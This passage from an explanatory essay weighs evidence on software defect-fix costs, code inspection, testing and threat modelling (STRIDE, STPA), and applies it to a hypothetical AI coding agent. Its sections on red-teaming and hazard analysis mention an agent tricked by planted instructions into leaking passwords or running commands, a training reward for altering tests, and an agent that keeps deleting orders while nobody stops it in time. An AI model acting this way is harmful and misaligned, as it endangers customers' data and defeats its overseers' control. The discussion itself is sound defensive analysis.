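The most substantial reply to Bossavit is *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018) by Ladkin, a specialist in system safety. Ladkin agrees that nobody has proved the claim but argues that managers still need a number. He reasons that one change to a requirement will cause several changes to the design, each design change will cause several changes to the code, and each code change will require several new tests. Ladkin argues that assuming the same multiple at every step is a reasonable simplification, and Boehm's careful study of a limited set of cases gave a multiple of 4.6.

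Ladkin's chain has three steps, so a multiple of 4.6 at each step gives 4.6³, or about 97, which is close to the famous ratio. A multiple of 2 gives 8, and a multiple of 10, which Ladkin says others have proposed, gives 1,000. A rough number is better than none if every value in the plausible range leads to the same decision, but this range is wide enough to change a release date by months.

### Severe defects and ordinary ones

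Severity explains some of the disagreement. *What We Have Learned About Fighting Defects* (2002), by Forrest Shull and colleagues, describes a series of online workshops with industry experts. Large organisations reported that a fix after delivery cost far more than an early one, 117 times as much at IBM and 137 times as much at Toshiba. For non-severe defects, the ratio was about 2 to 1. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The experts concluded that 100 to 1 was a usable rule for severe defects only.

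A mixture of the two kinds could produce almost any average. Suppose 5% of defects are severe, and that late discovery multiplies the cost of fixing these by 100 and the cost of fixing the others by 2. If all of them cost the same to fix early, the average ratio is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9.

The severe 5% of defects would account for nearly three quarters of the cost of late fixes, although a typical defect would cost only twice as much to fix late as early. The workshop figures are hard to verify because, as Menzies and colleagues point out, the companies did not provide the data behind them.

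### Records from 171 projects

The study by Menzies and colleagues is the largest on the subject, and its data are public. It uses records from teams that followed the Team Software Process, a project management method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers on these teams time their work with a stopwatch tool and log each defect that gets past the stage where it began, noting that stage and the one where they removed it. By November 2014 the institute's database held 47,376 defect logs from 212 projects. Menzies and colleagues excluded 41 projects that had too few defects and analysed the other 171, which ran between 2006 and 2014 and included banking systems, web portals and medical devices.

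The developers had estimated how long each defect took to find and fix, but their estimates left out time spent on things such as meetings and running the tests. Menzies and colleagues therefore divided all the working time spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects it removed. If three people each spend 30 minutes in a review and find six defects, each defect counts as 15 minutes. This figure includes the time spent noticing the problem, fixing it and checking the fix. The method can exaggerate the time per defect when a long test finds very few.

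The table gives the median time per defect in minutes, with the 90th percentile in brackets. Unit testing covers small parts of a program, integration testing the parts working together, and system testing the whole program.

| Where the defect began | Review at that stage | Unit testing | Integration testing | System testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 (42) | 10 (40) | 33 (95) | 24 (126) |
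| Design | 11 (37) | 11 (41) | 17 (75) | 13 (40) |
| Code | 10 (35) | 12 (45) | 14 (58) | 13 (47) |

A requirements defect took a median of 13 minutes to fix in review and 33 in integration testing, about two and a half times as long. The largest ratio between medians was 3, for defects from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes in requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The largest ratio at the 90th percentile was also 3. One of Boehm's older charts shows a fortyfold rise between requirements and the final acceptance tests, far larger than any increase in the new records.

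Menzies and colleagues then checked whether the differences between stages could be due to chance. They treated two stages as different only if the difference was statistically significant at the 99% level and larger than a small effect. By that standard, only the planning defects found in unit testing differed from the rest. They concluded that the records contained no evidence of the delayed issue effect, which they had defined strictly as a cost at a late stage that exceeds the combined costs at all earlier stages.

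The records are much better evidence against a hundredfold rise in fix times than against a doubling, because some combinations of stages had little more than 30 defects and fix times varied enormously. The middle half of the times for requirements defects in system testing spans 108 minutes, so the slowest quarter must have begun at 108 minutes or more. In requirements review, the slowest quarter began at 33 minutes or less. A threefold difference among the slower repairs could matter a good deal to a budget, even though the statistical procedure did not detect it.

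The projects were also small, whereas Boehm's steepest curve described large systems. The median project lasted 61 days, had a team of six and produced about 4,200 lines of code, so even a late defect had usually been in the system for only a few weeks. Menzies and colleagues found no steep rise in the subsets of projects they examined, but the largest subset had only 17 projects, and they accept that this analysis could not settle the question.

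All the teams followed the same disciplined method, which requires developers to review their own work and colleagues to inspect it before testing. The teams removed 44% of defects before coding. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that created the method. The researchers argue that the method mainly records work that teams would do anyway, but they also describe it as a process built to reduce risk, which may be why late fixes took little effort.

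Project records of this kind only allow comparisons between different defects, because no team fixes the same defect both early and late. The defects that reach system testing are those that earlier checks missed, and they may be harder or easier to repair for reasons unrelated to delay.

The data stop before delivery, but fixes are traditionally said to cost the most after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found a steep rise well before delivery, so some of it should have appeared in their own records. That is a fair reply if costs rise smoothly, but release can add a separate cost because the maker then has to get the repair to every user. Menzies and colleagues mention a 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel in which patching software in the field cost far more than correcting it in system testing.

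### Larger increases in later records

More recent data from the same institute show a steeper rise. In *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018) studied 35 projects at three companies to see whether automatic code-checking tools were worth their cost. They were interested in security, but their figures cover defects of every kind. They did not measure how severe the defects were or which ones an attacker could have exploited, and relied instead on earlier research that traced many security holes to ordinary programming errors.

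At an avionics company, developers took an average of 6 minutes to fix a design defect found in design review and 37 minutes to fix one found in unit testing. For coding defects, the average rose from 5 minutes in code review to 21 in unit testing. Each of these averages is based on hundreds or thousands of defects. At a company making business software, design defects took about 6 minutes to fix in review, 28 in unit testing, 56 in system testing and 119 between the end of development and release. The last figure is about twenty times the first, but the last two averages are based on only 20 defects found in system testing and seven found after development.

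These teams also used the Team Software Process, so the method alone does not keep fix times low. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement. Nichols and colleagues used the fix time that developers logged for each defect, while Menzies and colleagues divided the time for the whole session among the defects. At the third company, which made design software, the logged time in acceptance testing was about 7 minutes per defect, and the whole-session time was 149 minutes. Logged time better fits the marginal return formula for deciding where to put effort, because the formula already counts search hours as effort.

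Averages are also more useful than medians for budgeting, since a few slow repairs can take up much of a team's time. At the business software company, unit testing caught only 7% of the design defects, but these took 22% of the time developers spent fixing such defects.

In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones analysed 7,000 defects from one of the avionics projects. Fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of stages between making a mistake and finding it, so a defect found four stages later would take about twice as long to fix as one found one stage later, and a defect found nine stages later about three times as long. Jones simplified by treating all stages as equally far apart, but the result again lies between no increase and the traditional curve.

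Jones also objects that people who recommend early detection tend to forget how much effort it takes. Users may be unwilling to read a long requirements document but happy to try a working program, and some coding mistakes appear only when the parts run together. An easy fix is little help if finding the defect at that stage would take weeks.

Extra checks can also replace existing ones. The avionics company ran its tool during the stage when programmers were supposed to review their own code, and Nichols and colleagues suspect that the tool replaced the review. The tool caught fewer defects than they would expect from a good human reader, so the company may have removed fewer defects than before. They recommend running such tools after people have read the code and before testing begins.

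### Developers' time and users' losses

Most of these records include the developer's repair costs but not the harm to users. In the first example of the faulty coding agent, a late fix cost ten times as much as an early one, and a week of design work was worth $20,900. If the fix had cost the same at both stages, the week would still have been worth $20,000, because nearly all its value came from preventing customers' losses. Settling the argument over the delayed issue effect might therefore hardly change a company's decision.

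For an ordinary commercial system, the two kinds of cost may be similar. Boehm and Basili estimate, for example, that the defects in a billing system of average dependability cost about as much in use, through lost sales, wasted working time, lawsuits and so on, as the whole system costs to develop and maintain. For a system that can injure people or leak their passwords, the harm may be far larger than the programmers' wages.

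Harm is also concentrated in a few defects. In a study of nine large IBM products that Boehm and Basili cite, about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. Neither the median nor the 90th percentile of a set of fix times would reveal defects that rare. Menzies and colleagues did not consider severity, but they acknowledge that small errors have done enormous damage and give the Mars Climate Orbiter as an example. NASA lost that spacecraft in 1999 because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units that would have taken little work to correct before launch.

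The harm a defect would do before it is fixed can be reason enough to find it early, so a developer who cares about safety should treat a finding that early and late fixes take similar labour as weak evidence against early work. Where the harm is slight, as with a misspelt menu, labour matters more, and the records from the 171 projects suggest that a small team loses little by leaving such a defect until testing.

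### Which AI faults resemble expensive defects

A defect becomes expensive when a lot of other work depends on it. Menzies and colleagues accept that the delayed issue effect may still hold for the basic architecture of a large system. Their example is an aircraft carrier. Changing the hull is expensive once it is built, but the builders can keep revising the software for the lifts and radar displays as long as the connections between the parts are well defined.

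The coding agent has both kinds of fault. If its designers let it read stored passwords, engineers will build tools that rely on this access and customers will arrange their work around it. Withdrawing the access a year later means redesigning the tools and disrupting the customers' work, even though changing the permission itself takes a minute. A mistake in the page that displays the agent's results affects almost nothing else, so the small ratios that Menzies and colleagues found are a reasonable guide for that kind of fault.

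Harmful behaviour that a model has learned in training is more like a fault in a program's architecture than a mistake in one module. Boehm and Basili praise good architecture for keeping fixes cheap by confining them, but a model's behaviours are not stored in separate modules that a programmer can replace. Retraining can therefore disturb the model's other behaviour, and only experiments on training can show what such a repair costs.

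This makes the experts' figure for severe defects more relevant to AI hazards than the medians from small projects. But that figure has weaker support, because it rests on reports from a few large companies that did not publish their data. None of the records includes a trained model. A developer can reasonably expect a fundamental mistake in an AI system to be much more expensive to correct late, but has no good reason to use 100 in a formula as if it were a measured value.

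### When fixes go out every day

Boehm's first data come from a time when programmers worked with punched cards. Many companies now practise continuous delivery, which means releasing small changes as soon as they are ready, sometimes several times a day. This lowers the cost of fixes, partly because defects are corrected earlier. PMI's *Cost of Change on Software Teams* explains that a team that releases often hears from users sooner, so it makes the average correction after a shorter delay. PMI, a professional body for project managers, also says that Boehm's later research found the same rising costs in teams that work in short cycles. Both claims can be true, because a team whose costs rise steeply with delay can still spend little on fixes if it rarely leaves a defect unfixed for long.

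Modern tools may also narrow the gap between what late and early fixes cost. Programmers can now reorganise existing code quickly, and automated tests can recheck a system after every change. Distributing new versions has also become easier. Menzies and colleagues note that Facebook could send a new version of its 1.5-gigabyte program to its servers every day in 30 minutes. But Jones points out that updating software in a device without an internet connection may require the customer to send the device back or the maker to visit.

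AI systems fall at both ends of this range. If an agent runs on the company's own servers, a change to its permissions can reach customers as easily as an update to Facebook. Released copies of an open-weight model are even harder for the developer to update than the unconnected device. Even a fix that is easy to distribute can't be made until someone notices the fault, and it won't recover passwords that a thief has already copied.

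Jones warns that developers who can easily update a product may be tempted to skip thorough testing. Under the release-time model, shorter testing makes sense only if fast updates reduce users' losses as well as the developer's labour.

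## Experiments comparing reviews with tests

Project records show when a team found each defect, but not whether another method would have found it sooner. To find out, experimenters since the early 1970s have had some people read a program with known defects and others run it, but their results conflict.

### How an inspection works

In an inspection, people look for defects in a specification, design or program by reading it in a structured way, without running it. The best-known form is the IBM procedure that Michael Fagan described in 1976. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) breaks it into six steps.

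Suppose a programmer has written the code that decides which files the coding agent may delete. In the planning step, the organisers check that the code is ready and choose a team, usually of up to four people who work on related software. The programmer then gives the team an overview of what the code is for. Next, each reviewer studies the code alone and notes possible defects.

The fourth step is a meeting of at most two hours. One reviewer paraphrases the code aloud, and the others interrupt when they see an error. They record it and leave the solution to the author. In the fifth step, the author deals with every recorded issue. Finally, the moderator who ran the meeting checks the repairs and decides whether the code needs another inspection.

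### Reading code against running it

Basili and Selby ran one of the most cited experiments, which they reported in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985) and published in a journal in 1987. They recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, along with 42 advanced students, and used four small programs containing 34 defects. Each participant worked on three of the programs and used a different method on each, so a few very good programmers could not skew the result towards one method.

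Code readers worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong results. Structural testers studied the code and chose inputs that would run every statement in it. They saw the specification only afterwards, when they used it to judge the output.

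Among the professionals, code readers found on average 1.24 more defects per program than testers, equal to 16% of a program's defects, and about 1.5 more per hour. Functional testers found 1.11 more per program than structural testers. The professionals had mostly used functional testing in their work, and they still believed it was the most effective method. In the larger group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and structural testing found about one defect fewer per program. The smaller group of 13 students showed no difference between the methods.

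The methods also caught different defects. Readers were better at finding places where one part of a program relied on a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers were better at finding errors that sent the program down the wrong path. Structural testers did badly when a program lacked something it needed, and 44% of them found no defects of that kind. This makes sense, because a test designed to run every existing line gives the tester little reason to think about a missing one. If the coding agent's programmers forgot to make it ask for approval before deleting files, someone comparing the code with the specification would be more likely to notice than a structural tester.

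Basili and Selby also found that common signs of thorough testing can mislead. The testers ran 97% of the statements on average, but those who ran more did not find more defects. They reported only about 70% of the defects visible in the output of their own tests. When the professionals estimated what share of the defects they had found, the readers' estimates were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.79 with the true share. The functional testers' estimates had no correlation with it, so a manager could not have relied on them to decide when to stop testing.

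The programs were small enough for one person to understand completely, which probably helped the readers, but the code had no explanatory comments, which made reading harder. Basili and Selby caution against applying the results directly to other settings, and later experiments justified their caution.

### Results that change with the setting

Runeson and Andrews (2003), in *Detection or isolation of defects?*, ran an experiment in which students at Washington State University each inspected one program and tested another. When inspecting, the students followed scenarios of how people would use the program. When testing, they tried to make every decision in the code go each possible way. They found significantly more defects by testing, but testing also took significantly longer, so the number found per hour did not differ significantly. When inspecting, they located the underlying cause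 of a larger share of the defects they detected.

That advantage affects the cost of repair. As Wagner (2006) explains in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, finding the fault behind a failed test may take a good deal of time. An inspector finds the fault directly. A comparison that counts only the time until detection therefore understates the cost of testing.

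Two attempts to repeat the 2003 experiment gave different results, both described in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments* (Runeson, Stefik and Andrews, 2014). In the first, the same researchers used the same materials with a smaller group of students, and inspection and unit testing found similar numbers of defects. In the second, other researchers used new programs at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, and the ranking of the two methods reversed. *A comparative analysis of three replicated experiments comparing inspection and unit testing* (Runeson, Stefik and colleagues, 2011) found that differences in the participants and materials mattered more than the choice of method.

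This problem is common in software engineering. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews cite a survey of 133 repeated experiments. Researchers who repeated their own work confirmed the original result 82% of the time, while outside teams fully confirmed it only 26% of the time. A developer should therefore be wary of any single experiment in which one method did better, including Basili and Selby's.

*What do we know about defect detection methods* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies. It called the results somewhat inconclusive, but recommended inspection for requirements and design, and testing for code. The advice on requirements and design is safer, because a requirements document cannot be run, and it has some experimental support. Andersson, Thelin and Runeson had 51 master's students inspect the design of one version of a program and test another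 version, with 13 defects in one and 14 in the other. Inspection found more defects and found them faster, though the comparison left out the time needed to repair them. The advice to test code is harder to reconcile with the results from the NASA professionals, who did better by reading it.

The 2006 review also found that the methods catch different types of defect. Basili and Selby had reported the same, as had Runeson and Andrews. This result has held up better than any ranking of the methods, and when it holds, the mathematical models favour mixing them.

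### What an extra reviewer adds

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined how much code inspection is worth doing. The experiment took place on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where programmers were building a tool for developers of telephone switches. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, and one or two teams to each piece of code.

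Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that a single reviewer found fewer defects than two, but two found as many as four. The third and fourth reviewers therefore added working time but almost no benefit. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer and 13 used a team of four, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the larger team.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) analysed the same inspections further in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. They found that the reviewers, the code and its author accounted for much more of the variation in defects found than the number of people or teams did. Porter and Votta attributed 50% of the variation to the code and its reviewers and 3% to how the inspection was organised.

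The meeting, which Fagan treated as the main part of a review, may not be worth the time it takes. In an experiment with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals, people who read a document alone a second time found more defects than people who spent that time in a meeting, though meetings did help to remove false alarms. Porter and Votta also describe a trial in which 23 teams of three inspected requirements documents. Some reviewers received a procedure for finding one particular class of defect, others a general checklist, and others no aid. Reviewers with a specific procedure found more of the defects they were looking for and no fewer of the rest, while those with the checklist did no better than those with no aid. For the coding agent, this suggests asking one reviewer to trace every route to a stored password and another to trace every way of deleting a file, instead of giving both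 the same list of good practices.

Porter, Siy and Votta describe an organisation where inspections had reduced the number of defects found in testing but had hardly changed the number that customers reported. Rifkin and Deimel gave one group of 30 to 35 developers there a day and a half of training in how to read a program. Defect reports from that group's customers fell by 90%, while two untrained groups saw no change. Only one group was trained, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Before the training, the inspections were apparently finding defects that testing would have caught anyway.

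### Four assumptions behind the large savings

Companies have reported very large savings from inspection. Porter, Siy and Votta accept that inspections find defects, but argue that many of the claimed savings rest on assumptions that seldom hold.

One is that every defect found in inspection would otherwise have reached customers. At the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research, inspectors found about one defect per hour of work, and a defect reported by a customer took about 33 hours to repair. The company's study concluded that each hour of inspection saved 33 hours. But suppose testing would have caught 80% of those defects, at six hours each. The saving would then be

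0.2 × 33 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.4 hours.

Inspection would still be a good investment, but worth about a third of the advertised figure.

Another assumption is that inspection and testing find the same defects. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory compared the 1.6 hours that inspections took per defect with the 5 to 17 hours needed to fix one found in testing. However, many of the defects inspectors found did not affect how the software behaved, so no test would have found them, and finding them at inspection saved no time in testing. Porter, Siy and Votta report that 60% of the issues recorded at inspection meetings in an industrial study were of this kind. The final analysis of the Lucent inspections classes 60% of the issues as changes to readability or coding style, 22% as false alarms and only 18% as true defects. Readable code makes later mistakes less likely, but a company should not count a readability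 change as a failure prevented.

Studies also tend to assume that each defect found early reduces testing in proportion. In practice, testers usually run the same set of tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code. A project at Hewlett-Packard shows how much can depend on this. Its inspections took 90 hours and found 12 critical and 78 non-critical defects. The company assumed a saving of 20 hours of testing for each critical defect and 6 hours of maintenance for each of the others:

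20 × 12 + 6 × 78 − 90 = 618 hours.

Tests of small parts of the same program took about 6 hours per defect found. If those tests would also have caught the 12 critical defects, and the non-critical ones were not worth fixing, the calculation becomes 6 × 12 − 90, a loss of 18 hours. This calculation is deliberately harsh, because some of the 90 hours were spent on the non-critical defects. The true saving could lie almost anywhere between the two results.

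The last assumption is that technology does not change. Fagan's figures were already about 20 years old when Porter, Siy and Votta wrote. By then, automatic tools could find some of the defects that reviewers spent their time on, and faster computers had made extensive testing practical.

Inspections also delay the release, an effect that most of the studies left out. One version of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch, with about half a million lines of new and changed code, could need around 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. Porter, Siy and Votta estimate that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70. Much of the delay comes from waiting. At Lucent, the median inspection took 21 working days from request to final repair, although most meetings lasted less than two hours.

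### The same assumptions in AI red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from an AI system. Developers often report how many problems their red team found, but this number can overstate how many disasters the red team prevented.

Suppose testers find 100 prompts that make the coding agent try to send a customer's password to an outside server. If a block on internet access would have stopped 95 of those attempts, the testers should get credit only for the other five. Finding even those five may be important if attackers would keep searching until they found one of them.

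Red-teaming also finds different problems from those that appear in ordinary use. A tester who tries to trick the agent may never see it delete the wrong folder six hours into a routine job. Multiplying the number of red-team findings by the average cost of a real incident ignores both this difference and the severity of each finding. A red team that wants a high count can fill its report with rude replies and publicly available information, much as the inspectors at Lucent filled theirs with complaints about coding style.

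Each red-team finding doesn't remove a fixed amount of later work. A careful company will run its standard evaluations and keep its monitoring team however many problems the red team finds. Some findings add work, because the company has to retrain the model and repeat tests it had already completed. The main reason for red-teaming therefore has to be the harm it prevents.

Finally, the results apply to one version of a model, with particular tools, against the attacks known at the time. Giving the agent a web browser allows attacks that an earlier red team had no reason to try. The effort needed to find an attack also changes as software gets better at generating them. An expert who spends a day on an attack that a program could have found overnight adds little, so experts should probably work on the attacks that programs miss.

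### What people can inspect in an AI system

Much of the coding agent is ordinary text that people can read. Reviewers can check its specification for, say, whether permission to "clean up the project" includes permission to delete backups. They can compare the agent's permissions with what its tasks require. They can also search the surrounding code, including the program that scores the model during training, for loopholes such as a reward for altering a test.

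Training data is also readable, but there is far too much of it for reviewers to read it all. If one document in 100,000 contains a harmful instruction, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including one. Reviewers therefore have to rely on automatic searches, which work best for problems that someone has already thought of.

The method that worked for Basili and Selby's readers depends on dividing a program into pieces, stating what each piece does, and checking the combined result. This is hard to do with the model's learned parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training, with no written specification for any of them. A parameter can contribute to many behaviours, each of which can depend on a vast number of parameters. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to recognisable ideas, but they cannot yet read a model from end to end and rule out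 a dangerous behaviour.

Developers therefore rely heavily on tests to find faults in the model itself. They may see a failure without learning its cause, and they may have little idea how many failures they have missed. This makes it more valuable to inspect the readable parts of the system, because a sound limit on permissions can contain faults in the model that nobody has found.

### How AI changes the price of checking code

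At Lucent, inspections took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a team that writes 10,000 lines a month needs 220 person-hours of inspection, or 440 if AI doubles its output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

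A constant reversal rate is good news about average quality, but the number of reversals still grows with the number of changes. If a firm reverses 2% of its changes, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises the number of reversals from 20 to 40. People also reverse only the mistakes they notice, so the rate is weak evidence about rare security flaws.

AI can take over part of the checking as well. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks every step. This used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.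 In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

Because a computer checks the proof, reviewers do not have to trust the AI that wrote it, but they still have to read the statement it proves. For example, one result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error. This guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size.

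The developer of the coding agent could use the same approach on the code that enforces permissions, and prove that the code refuses every request to delete a file outside the current project. If the agent had no other way to delete files, it couldn't delete those files even if an attacker controlled the model. Such a proof would replace many hours of reading code, but someone would still have to decide whether the rule was right. If the backups were stored inside the project folder, the agent could delete them without breaking the rule, and a reviewer would be more likely to notice that by reading the specification than by checking the proof.

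## Trials of threat modelling and hazard analysis

A computer can prove that the coding agent obeys a rule about deleting files, but someone has to think of the rule first. Tests and monitoring also depend on foresight. Testers sometimes find failures they did not expect, but they mostly look for the ones on their list. If no designer thought to record which files the agent opens, the monitoring team will have no such records to search.

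Design work can also remove a danger instead of guarding against it. If the company never gives the agent the power to merge its own changes, it does not have to test how the agent uses that power or watch for misuse. The decision causes little disruption if the company makes it before customers rely on the feature.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes survived testing. Manufacturers do test how engines cope with bird strikes, but this is one step among many. They criticise AI researchers for basing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, mainly on tests of the finished model. A weak point in the analogy is that aircraft designers can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds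 it, while AI developers cannot work out from a training plan everything a model will do, so the value of design work depends on how many dangers people can foresee.

### STRIDE and the threats it misses

STRIDE is a threat modelling method from Microsoft, named after the initials of six types of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as a legitimate user or program | An attacker gives the agent orders from a stolen customer account |
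| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission | An attacker edits the project rules that the agent reads before each task |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | The logs do not show whether the agent or an engineer deleted a folder |
| Information disclosure | Private information reaches the wrong person | The agent copies a password into a public bug report |
| Denial of service | A system becomes unavailable to its users | An attacker floods the agent with jobs, so customers' jobs never finish |
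| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access they should not have | A planted instruction makes the agent run a command that the attacker could not |

The team first draws a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and data stores, and writes down its assumptions, such as whether outsiders can read the traffic. It then matches each part of the diagram to the threats that can affect it. For example, all six types of threat can affect a running program, but only spoofing and repudiation can affect an outside user. For each match, the team looks up specific attacks in a checklist and discards those that its assumptions rule out. Finally, it writes up the remaining threats, with ways to prevent or detect them.

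*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well students could do threat modelling. Over two years, ten teams of final-year master's students analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Each team worked for about 25 hours, half of it on writing up. Excluding the time spent writing up, the teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour. Of the threats they reported, 81% were correct, but they found only 36% of the threats that applied to the system.

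In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security already built in. They drew much larger diagrams and spent nearly 74 hours each, but found only 0.5 correct threats an hour. Of the threats they reported, 76% were correct, and they found 31% of the threats that applied. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports that later experiments on a version of STRIDE gave similar values.

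Individual teams' results varied widely around the averages. In the first two years, one team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, much like the functional testers in Basili and Selby's experiment.

Professionals might do better, although these students had more training in threat modelling than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly get. The 36% probably overstates the share of threats the teams found, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in STRIDE's own catalogue. A catalogue from that period would not have included a bug report that hijacks a language model, so the researchers would not have counted that threat as missed if a team overlooked it.

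Adding a second team may uncover more threats. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two types of threat that teams missed most and found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If each team missed 64% of threats and one team's misses were unrelated to another's, two teams would together find 59% (1 − 0.64²) and three would find 74%. The gain would be smaller if some threats are harder for everyone to see, but a second team could still be a better use of 25 hours than more time for the first.

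The third-year teams also gave some evidence that threat modelling changes what people look for later. They wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. The first time, all four teams assumed that the system would know who its users were, although they had been instructed to deal with this. Afterwards they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. Some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the problem, since no team did the second round without STRIDE.

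A team can list many threats and still miss the important ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it until the end. People who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner.

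### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) followed what happened when people acted on their own analysis. The participants were 25 of the 67 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. They used Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, rather than STRIDE. Each person identified the asset their work most depended on, such as a firewall, and what that asset needed to function. They then asked what could disrupt each of those needs, who could take advantage, and how to prevent it.

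After a one-hour class, the employees took an average of 37 minutes each to complete the analysis. They proposed 147 measures. They reported that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences, and the city already had 36% in place.

The city adopted some of the proposals, and Stevens and colleagues checked its records 120 days later. It had installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored machines, and these had detected 541 intrusion attempts. It had required a second proof of identity for 80 accounts, which had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. It had invited outside researchers to search one of its web services for flaws for 24 hours, and they had found three that were previously unknown.

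This is better evidence than a list of threats, but it does not show how much harm the city avoided. The engineer in charge of the sensors said that all 541 attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have. The trial had no comparison group, and a checklist might have prompted several of the measures, which were standard advice. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the official standards and had still not taken these steps.

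The systems were already in use, so the trial does not show what the same analysis would have achieved during design. It does show how the stages can support each other. The city used threat modelling to decide where to use sensors, which are a form of monitoring, and where to search for flaws, which is a form of testing. A company that credited the whole benefit to monitoring and testing might cut the short analysis that guided them.

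### STPA on an agent that changes live systems

STRIDE focuses on attackers, but the coding agent could do serious damage without an attacker. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. It covers people and organisations as well as machines, and analysts use it to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended.

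Suppose an online shop lets the agent change the systems its customers are using. In the first of the analysis's four steps, the team identifies the losses it wants to avoid, such as losing customers' orders, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the agent is deleting orders and nobody can stop it in time.

Next, the team maps who controls what. Managers set the agent's permissions, the engineer on duty starts and stops the agent, and the agent changes the database. Information flows back through error alerts from the database and the agent's reports on its work.

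In the third step, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities. The table shows them for two of the shop's control actions.

| How the action could be unsafe | The agent changes the database | The engineer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The agent updates the shop's program but not the database, so orders fail | The agent goes on deleting orders |
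| Someone takes it when it does harm | The agent deletes a column that still holds addresses | The agent is halfway through a repair, and the shop stays offline |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes old records before copying them | The engineer acts after most orders have gone |
| Too short or too long | The agent copies only half the records | The agent restarts after an hour and resumes deleting |

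The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. The engineer might stop the agent too late because the alert takes 10 minutes to arrive and company rules require a manager's approval, which takes another 20. If the agent deletes 200 orders a minute, the shop loses 6,000 orders. Halving the alert delay would save 1,000 of them, and letting the engineer stop the agent without approval would save 4,000. Limiting the agent to 100 deletions without approval would save 5,900 and keep the loss to 100 however slowly people reacted.

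The alert system in this example works, and the engineer follows the rules. Testing the model would not reveal either delay, because both come from how the company organises its work.

### How STPA compares with older methods

Engineers have long used two other methods. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system could fail. Both could miss the slow approval rule, because nothing has broken.

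In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees to write safety requirements for software. Each of three groups applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per hour than FMEA.

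Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these percentages recall, but they add up to 100%, which suggests that they only divide up what the groups wrote. They do not show how many real dangers every group missed. STPA did cover more types of requirement, 70% compared with 60% for FMEA and 30% for fault trees. But when Sulaman (2017) compared STPA and FMEA on a single forward collision avoidance system, they gave similar results.

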